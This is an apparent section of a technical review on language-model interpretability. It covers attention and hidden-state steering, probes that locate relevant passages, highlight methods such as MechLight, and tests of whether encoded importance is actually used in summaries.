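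Kadir and Sonntag likewise found that blocking the view of heads chosen with the original gaze method had no clear effect on answers about a photograph, but blocking the view of heads chosen by attention from all of the question's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12. So which heads seem to matter also depends on which tokens' attention researchers record.

### Changing which document a model follows

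An intervention can also change the selection without targeting any head. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters two documents that contradict each other. One says that Ireland gained independence in 1922, the other 1985. The researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 13 over the tokens where the model commits to an answer, separately for answers from document 1 ($\mu_1$) and document 2 ($\mu_2$). They used the difference as a direction and added it to the hidden states during new answers:

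$$v = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \delta\, s\, v,$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the entries in $h$ and $\delta$ sets the strength. They tested 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders.

| Direction added | Answers from document 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Towards document 2 ($\delta = 3$) | 74.7% |
| Towards document 1 ($\delta = -3$) | 32.2% |
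| Random direction | 51.0–52.3% |

The random direction is a good control because it makes a change of the same size without favouring a document. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

The direction separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly on new questions, but much less clearly before the model started to answer. It may therefore represent an answer already taking shape, and the model may choose between the documents earlier. Assefa and Cho also found about 156 neurons, mostly in the feed-forward parts of layers 11–14, whose outputs line up with the direction. A search limited to attention heads would miss these neurons, though the researchers did not test whether removing them changes the model's choice.

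Adding a vector to hidden states can also redirect attention, because later layers compute their queries and keys from those states. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that changing the queries can draw attention away from the tokens a head normally relies on.

The closest test on summaries, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), successfully used directions of this kind to change which topic a summary focuses on. Adding an instruction to the prompt gave stronger control. Applying the directions at high strength led to repetition and invented facts. However, each direction represents a topic and may not be the signal the model uses to rank a document's content.

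### Drawing attention to marked text

Several methods let users mark part of a prompt and increase the attention it receives. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, do this in every head, but only as far as needed. If a token gives the marked text a share $\psi$ of its attention, and the target share $\psi^*$ is higher, they add

$$\log\frac{\psi^*}{\psi}$$

to the marked tokens' scores. With a current share of 2% and a target of 10%, this multiplies their weights by five before softmax rescales everything, and the new share is about 9.3%.

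One test of this used HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Marking those facts raised the share of exactly correct answers from 54% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. On an instruction-following test, marking the instructions raised the share of prompts where the model followed all of them from 42% to 51%. Steering a single head in one layer, or all the heads of one layer, often gave worse results than no steering.

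This seems to conflict with the comic strip results, where redirecting all the heads ruined the output. The results probably differ because of how strongly attention was redirected, since a target of 10% leaves most of each head's attention free. With an extreme target, this method also produced incoherent text.

In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the keys of the marked tokens instead. They first find the directions in which a word's key shifts when the question makes the word relevant. Their method, SEKA, then amplifies those directions in heads where the shift is large, mostly in the middle-to-late layers. In one test, the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one, and the researchers mark the new one. The table shows how often the model favours the new fact over the old one.

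| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| Asterisks around the new fact | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| PASTA, an older method that rescales attention weights | 97.2% | 68.3% |
| SEKA | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Random directions, selected heads | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.1% | 61.0% |

In Qwen3-4B, boosting the marked tokens along random directions achieved most of the effect, but in Gemma the learned directions mattered much more. Li, Niu and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Boosting roughly the middle twenty passages improved answers in those cases, while boosting all 30 could make the problem slightly worse.

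Neither study tested what happens when the marked text is irrelevant. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave that to future work. Without that test, it's hard to tell how much a model still relies on its own weighting of the content once its attention has been redirected. The marks also come from outside the model, like the tagger's labels in BART. *HAS* (2026), a method for video summaries, learns which few heads to steer but also depends on a separate program for the highlights.

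### What a forced change leaves open

A head that only copies from wherever it attends would pass all these steering tests. Pointing it at the captain's career may make the career appear in the summary, even if another part of the network normally determines where the head attends. Redirecting the gaze heads, for example, changes the answer, although earlier heads normally supply the location they read, and the model can often answer without the gaze heads attending to the image.

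A test of whether the heads that match summary importance carry the selection could use the ferry story. Suppose the model's short summaries report that the passengers are safe and leave out the captain's career. Researchers would first choose the best-matching heads on other documents, then run three tests:

1. **Redirect the heads.** Move a moderate share of their attention from the sentence about the passengers to the one about the captain's career. Do this separately while the model reads and while it writes, because Zhou and colleagues recorded attention only during reading. Check which facts appear in the summary, and compare the result with many random sets of heads from the same layers.
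2. **Copy a natural change.** Prepare a second instruction of the same length that asks for a summary for someone interested in the captain's experience. Record the heads' attention to the article under that instruction and impose it on a run with the ordinary one. This avoids attention patterns that the model would never produce itself.
3. **Block a natural change.** Give the model the second instruction, but hold the heads' attention to the article at its values from the ordinary run. If the captain's career drops out of the summary again, the instruction works through these heads. If it stays, the model has another route.

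The third test matters most because it starts from a change in selection that the model makes by itself. A positive result would still not show where the selection begins, since the heads could be reading a choice made in earlier layers, as the gaze heads do. Copying states from those layers between the two runs would help locate where the choice is made.

An instruction to focus on the captain may also work differently from the process by which the model ordinarily selects what is important in a story. To test that ordinary process, researchers could keep the ordinary instruction and replace an earlier paragraph with one of equal length that, for example, reports doubts about the captain's licence. This would make the sentence about the captain's career more important without changing its wording or position. The second and third tests could then compare the two versions of the article.

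## Whether the marked content is the content the model uses

Redirecting a model's attention to marked content shows that the model can use that content, but not how much of the information in its hidden states affects the answer in an ordinary run. A probe or an attention head may pick out the right passage even when the answer depends on something else.

### Probes that locate the passage when the answer is wrong

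*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap "know but don't tell". The paper tests Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on two tasks. In one, the prompt lists 100 pairs of random identifiers and asks for the partner of one identifier. In the other, the prompt contains 30 documents, only one of which answers the question.

The researchers put the needed pair or document in one of eleven positions, from the start of the list to the end, and ran 110,000 prompts. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict this position from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The eleven positions were equally common, so guessing would be right 9% of the time. The test prompts contained different pairs and documents from the training prompts. A probe could therefore do better than guessing only if the hidden state reflected a comparison between the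 question and the passages.

For the pairs, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and was perfect by layer 13. For the documents, accuracy peaked around layer 18 at most positions, and it took more layers to locate a document in the middle than one at the start. In both tasks, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. With the pairs, it was almost always right even when the model answered wrongly or wrote that the information was missing.

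The comparison favours the probe, which only has to choose among eleven positions, while the model has to copy 32 random digits and letters without a mistake or put an answer into words. The model could locate the right pair every time and still fail. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and answering from it are different abilities. Asking the model for the document's number would be a fairer test of what it can report.

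The results by layer suggest that the model locates the relevant document before it forms an answer. Using the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state directly into a prediction of the next word, the researchers found that the probability of the right answer hardly rose before layer 20, shortly after most of the location peaks. In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, the model also answered less accurately when the relevant document was at a position that the probes located only in later layers. Locating the document late may leave the model too few layers to read it. But a position deep in a long prompt could also cause both the late peak and the wrong answers.

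### Where the information is lost

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* defines the gap as a ratio. If $V$ is the right answer, $H$ the hidden state from which the model answers and $Y$ the answer it gives, then

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. A probe that is right 95% of the time recovers about 0.71 bits, while the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time carry about 0.19 bits. The ratio is at most 0.26, so roughly three quarters of the available information is missing from the answers.

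A low ratio doesn't show where the information was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample. A model computes a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and the final hidden state records which. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0. It gives answer 1 a logit of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right. It therefore always answers 0, and a probe on the hidden state finds the right answer every time the model gets it wrong. But the logits also reveal the right answer, so the information did reach the output scores and was just too weak to change which answer the model picked.

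The comparison used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each prompt assigned six tasks to six names and then asked for the task of one name. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the final hidden state picked the right task 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the logits 18.1%. These results show no sign that the last step discards information, but the decoders had only 20 training examples per task and could have missed a moderate loss.

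Steering had a larger effect. In a separate set of prompts, Ravulapalli and Chadha shifted the hidden states at one layer away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This repaired 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a shift of the same size in a random direction. The later layers can evidently respond to the direction the probe found, but as with redirected attention, this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses it.

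### Comparing hidden states with the model's own answers

How large the gap looks also depends on how researchers ask the model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report that hidden states contain far more information about right answers than the model's output does. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, appended each possible answer in turn, and recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token. The average difference between right and wrong answers gave a direction:

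$$\delta = \text{mean}_i\big[\,h(Q_i, A_i^{\text{right}}) - \text{mean}_w\, h(Q_i, w)\,\big],$$

where $w$ runs over the wrong answers to question $Q_i$. For new questions, they chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48% to 80%. The researchers sensibly chose the layer on separate questions and checked the simple average against a trained probe, which did about as well. The 48% baseline is the weak point, because it came from comparing the probability the model assigned to each answer's text, without showing it the options side by side. The model may do better when it can compare the options directly, which would make the gap smaller.

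The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA improved accuracy on it by 38 to 52 points, but a direction fitted to science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from wording, since TruthfulQA's right answers tend to be more cautiously worded than its wrong ones.

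The advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had it write five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's ordinary answer (36.0%). Perfect selection would have scored 46.7%. The researchers attribute this to the format, because these answers were longer than the ones used to fit the direction.

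Two other studies used more demanding comparisons and found much smaller gains from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, such as the question's category, and found that hidden states were at most 3 percentage points better at predicting whether an answer was correct.

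All these results are about correctness, so they provide little direct evidence about the probes for importance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* distinguishes correctness from refusal. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, and a model need not represent it. Whether to refuse a question is the model's own decision, so something in its hidden states must produce the refusal. Importance measured from a model's own summaries is more like refusal. If the model keeps the grounding of the ferry and drops the captain's career, some internal difference must lead to that choice. That difference need not be a score attached to each word, and it may arise only as the model writes.

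The choice of comparison matters for importance too. Llama-3.1-8B's written ranking of a whole chat history was far worse than the ranking from its best heads, but on other searches its written rankings of small batches were nearly as good as the heads' rankings. Much of the first gap may come from asking a model of this size to rank a whole history, which it can't handle.

### Highlights from the head that pushes the answer

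Most of the searches so far start from a measure of importance and look for internal states that match it. MechLight instead starts from the answer, finds the attention head that contributed most to it, and highlights the words that head attended to. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. It also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

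Suppose a prompt falsely states that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara, and then asks where they are. The model can answer "Ankara" from the text or "Newport" from memory. Let $r_h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the hidden state just before the answer, and $W_a$ the vector with which the model computes the logit of answer $a$. The head's score is

$$S_h = W_{\text{Ankara}} \cdot r_h - W_{\text{Newport}} \cdot r_h.$$

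MechLight scores each head by the amount it adds to the logit of "Ankara" minus the amount it adds to that of "Newport". A head that adds 2.0 to "Ankara" and 1.8 to "Newport" scores 0.2, while one that adds 1.1 to "Ankara" and subtracts 0.4 from "Newport" scores 1.5. When the model answers "Ankara", MechLight selects the head with the highest score, and when it answers "Newport", the head with the lowest. MechLight then uses that head's attention weights at the moment of answering as the highlight.

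The false statement contradicts what the model would otherwise answer, so the answer shows which source the model used. Sun and colleagues could therefore check highlights against a known source. They used four kinds of prompt: one passage that contradicts the model's memory, one irrelevant passage, two passages that contradict both its memory and each other, and one irrelevant passage followed by a contradicting one. They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets.

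The table compares MechLight with three older methods. Ablation replaces one token at a time and measures the change in the answer's logit. Integrated gradients estimates each token's effect on that logit from the network's gradients. The attention method uses one head from the last layer. The first two rows give the share of uncertainty about the source that the five highest scores remove. The last two rows give the reciprocal rank of the answer word, which is 1 for first place and 0.33 for third.

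| Test | MechLight | Ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or memory, contradicting passage | 16.5% | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Which of two passages | 24.9% | 17.9% | lower | lower |
| Finding the answer word, one passage | 0.345 | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 |
| Finding the answer word, two passages | 0.526 | – | 0.436 | 0.162 |

MechLight did best overall, but its highlights removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used. It also had an advantage, because it requires both competing answers and the one the model gave as inputs, which in these prompts is enough to identify the source. A plain search for the word "Ankara" would locate the answer perfectly. The test is therefore a minimum requirement, and a highlight that fails it deserves little trust when the source is unknown.

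All the methods got worse with longer texts. With two long passages, MechLight and the attention method favoured the first one even when the answer came from the second, while ablation and integrated gradients favoured the second. Swapping the passages did not change which position each method favoured, so these preferences do not depend on content. They could come from the models, the methods or both.

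Sun and colleagues also inspected 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied its answer from the text but the answer wasn't among the top five words. In short texts, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words like "The". In longer ones, they often fell on names and descriptions next to the answer. Some of these highlights may be less wrong than they look, because a word that follows "Ankara" can carry information about it in its hidden state, and a head could read the answer from there.

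The score also leaves out indirect effects. A later layer can cancel what a head adds, and a head that works only through later heads may score near zero. In the comic-strip model, for example, the heads that match a word to a panel act before the heads that read the panel. A method based on direct contributions would tend to find the last heads that read a passage and miss the components that selected it.

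Highlights from integrated gradients and attention had done well on the usual deletion tests of faithfulness, but they gave little indication of which source the model had used. Sun concludes that a high faithfulness score doesn't make a highlight a good indicator of context use.

### Whether later tokens read the upper layers

A model can encode importance correctly without using it. The hidden states of an article's words can influence the summary only if later tokens attend to them, because the model's next-word predictions within the article are discarded. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so later tokens can't attend to the output of the last layer. If a probe finds importance in the last layer's hidden states for the article's words, the information there can't affect the summary.

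Zhou and colleagues recorded attention while the models read the prompt, and in the Qwen2.5 models it matched importance best in the final layers. The attention recorded in the very last layer can't have shaped the summary, except for that of the prompt's last token, because no later layer can use what the heads add to the earlier words. The same heads may still attend to similar words when the model writes.

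For layers below the last, it takes an experiment to find out whether the model uses the marked content. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) changed the hidden states of all tokens before the current one, from a chosen layer upward. In one test they froze the states, so that later layers kept reading those from the chosen layer. In another they replaced the states with random vectors of the same length. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each, and used Llemma 7B for arithmetic.

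| Task | Frozen states | Random states |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | No loss in the top half | No loss in the top 30% |
| Sums with single digits | Almost no loss in the top half | Almost no loss in the top 10% |
| Questions on a paragraph | No loss from layer 20 (Llama 2), 25 (Yi) or 30 (Mistral) | No loss from layers 25–27 in Llama 2, some loss in the others |
| News summaries | No loss in about the top 30% for Llama 2, small loss for Mistral | Clear loss in Llama 2 and Mistral, none in Yi's top layers |

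The researchers also swapped the hidden states of single words. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the hidden states of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. Doing this in the lower layers changed the answer to Paris. In the top third, the models still answered Rome, because they had already extracted the relevant information from the word.

The summaries are the most relevant case, and there the two versions of the experiment gave different results. Replacing the states of earlier tokens with random ones did clear damage in two of the three models, so the upper layers still use something from those tokens. Freezing the states at around layer 20 did little damage, so what the upper layers added to them afterwards was mostly unnecessary. The model would therefore probably not use an importance signal that first appears in those later additions, but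 it could still use one that is already present at layer 20.

On news, Zhou and colleagues' probes did best about 56% of the way up Llama-3.2-1B and 67% of the way up Qwen2.5-14B. Llama 2 tolerated freezing from roughly 62–70% of the way up, so these peaks lie near the point where reading declines. On chats, the best layer for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 25 of 28, well past that point. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. It also matters less if importance is almost as easy to predict from lower layers, as it was on the chats.

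The experiment is a limited test of importance. It changed every earlier token, including the instruction and the words of the summary so far, so the damage from random states could come from the model losing information about what it had just written. The experiment also used 100 articles and a score based on word overlap, so a summary could lose one fact and gain another without much change in the result.

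### From encoded to used

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information a network represents, the information its later computations use, and the role a component plays. They warn that interventions can mislead researchers about a component's role. For example, in zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that depend on the region. Random vectors in a hidden state may similarly disrupt the layers above.

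For importance in hidden states, the step from "encoded" to "used" would need several kinds of evidence:

1. The probe beats the same probe on randomised networks, and also beats simple predictors such as word type and position.
2. Later tokens read the states at that layer. To test this, researchers could freeze or replace only the article's tokens, leave the instruction and the summary so far intact, and check which facts the summary keeps.
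3. A natural change in importance carries over. Researchers could take the version of the ferry story that reports doubts about the captain's licence, and copy the hidden states of its later sentence about the captain's career into the ordinary version. If the career now appears in the summary, those states carry something that affects selection.
4. The effect comes from the part that the probe reads. Copying only the component along the probe's direction should then work nearly as well as copying the whole state, and better than random directions.
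5. The effect is specific to selection. The model should still answer direct questions about the captain correctly, and the rest of the summary should change only as far as the length limit requires.

The fourth condition is hard to meet. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many features of the puzzles from its hidden states, and replacing whole states had strong effects. But removing only the directions the probes had found had about as little effect as removing random directions.

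Failure at the third step would be harder to interpret. The model may weigh the facts only when it writes, by attending to both the paragraph about the licence and the sentence about the career. The hidden states of the career sentence would then have little effect by themselves, even though the model treats the career as more important. One could test this by repeating the copying with the hidden states of the summary's own tokens, just before the model mentions the captain.
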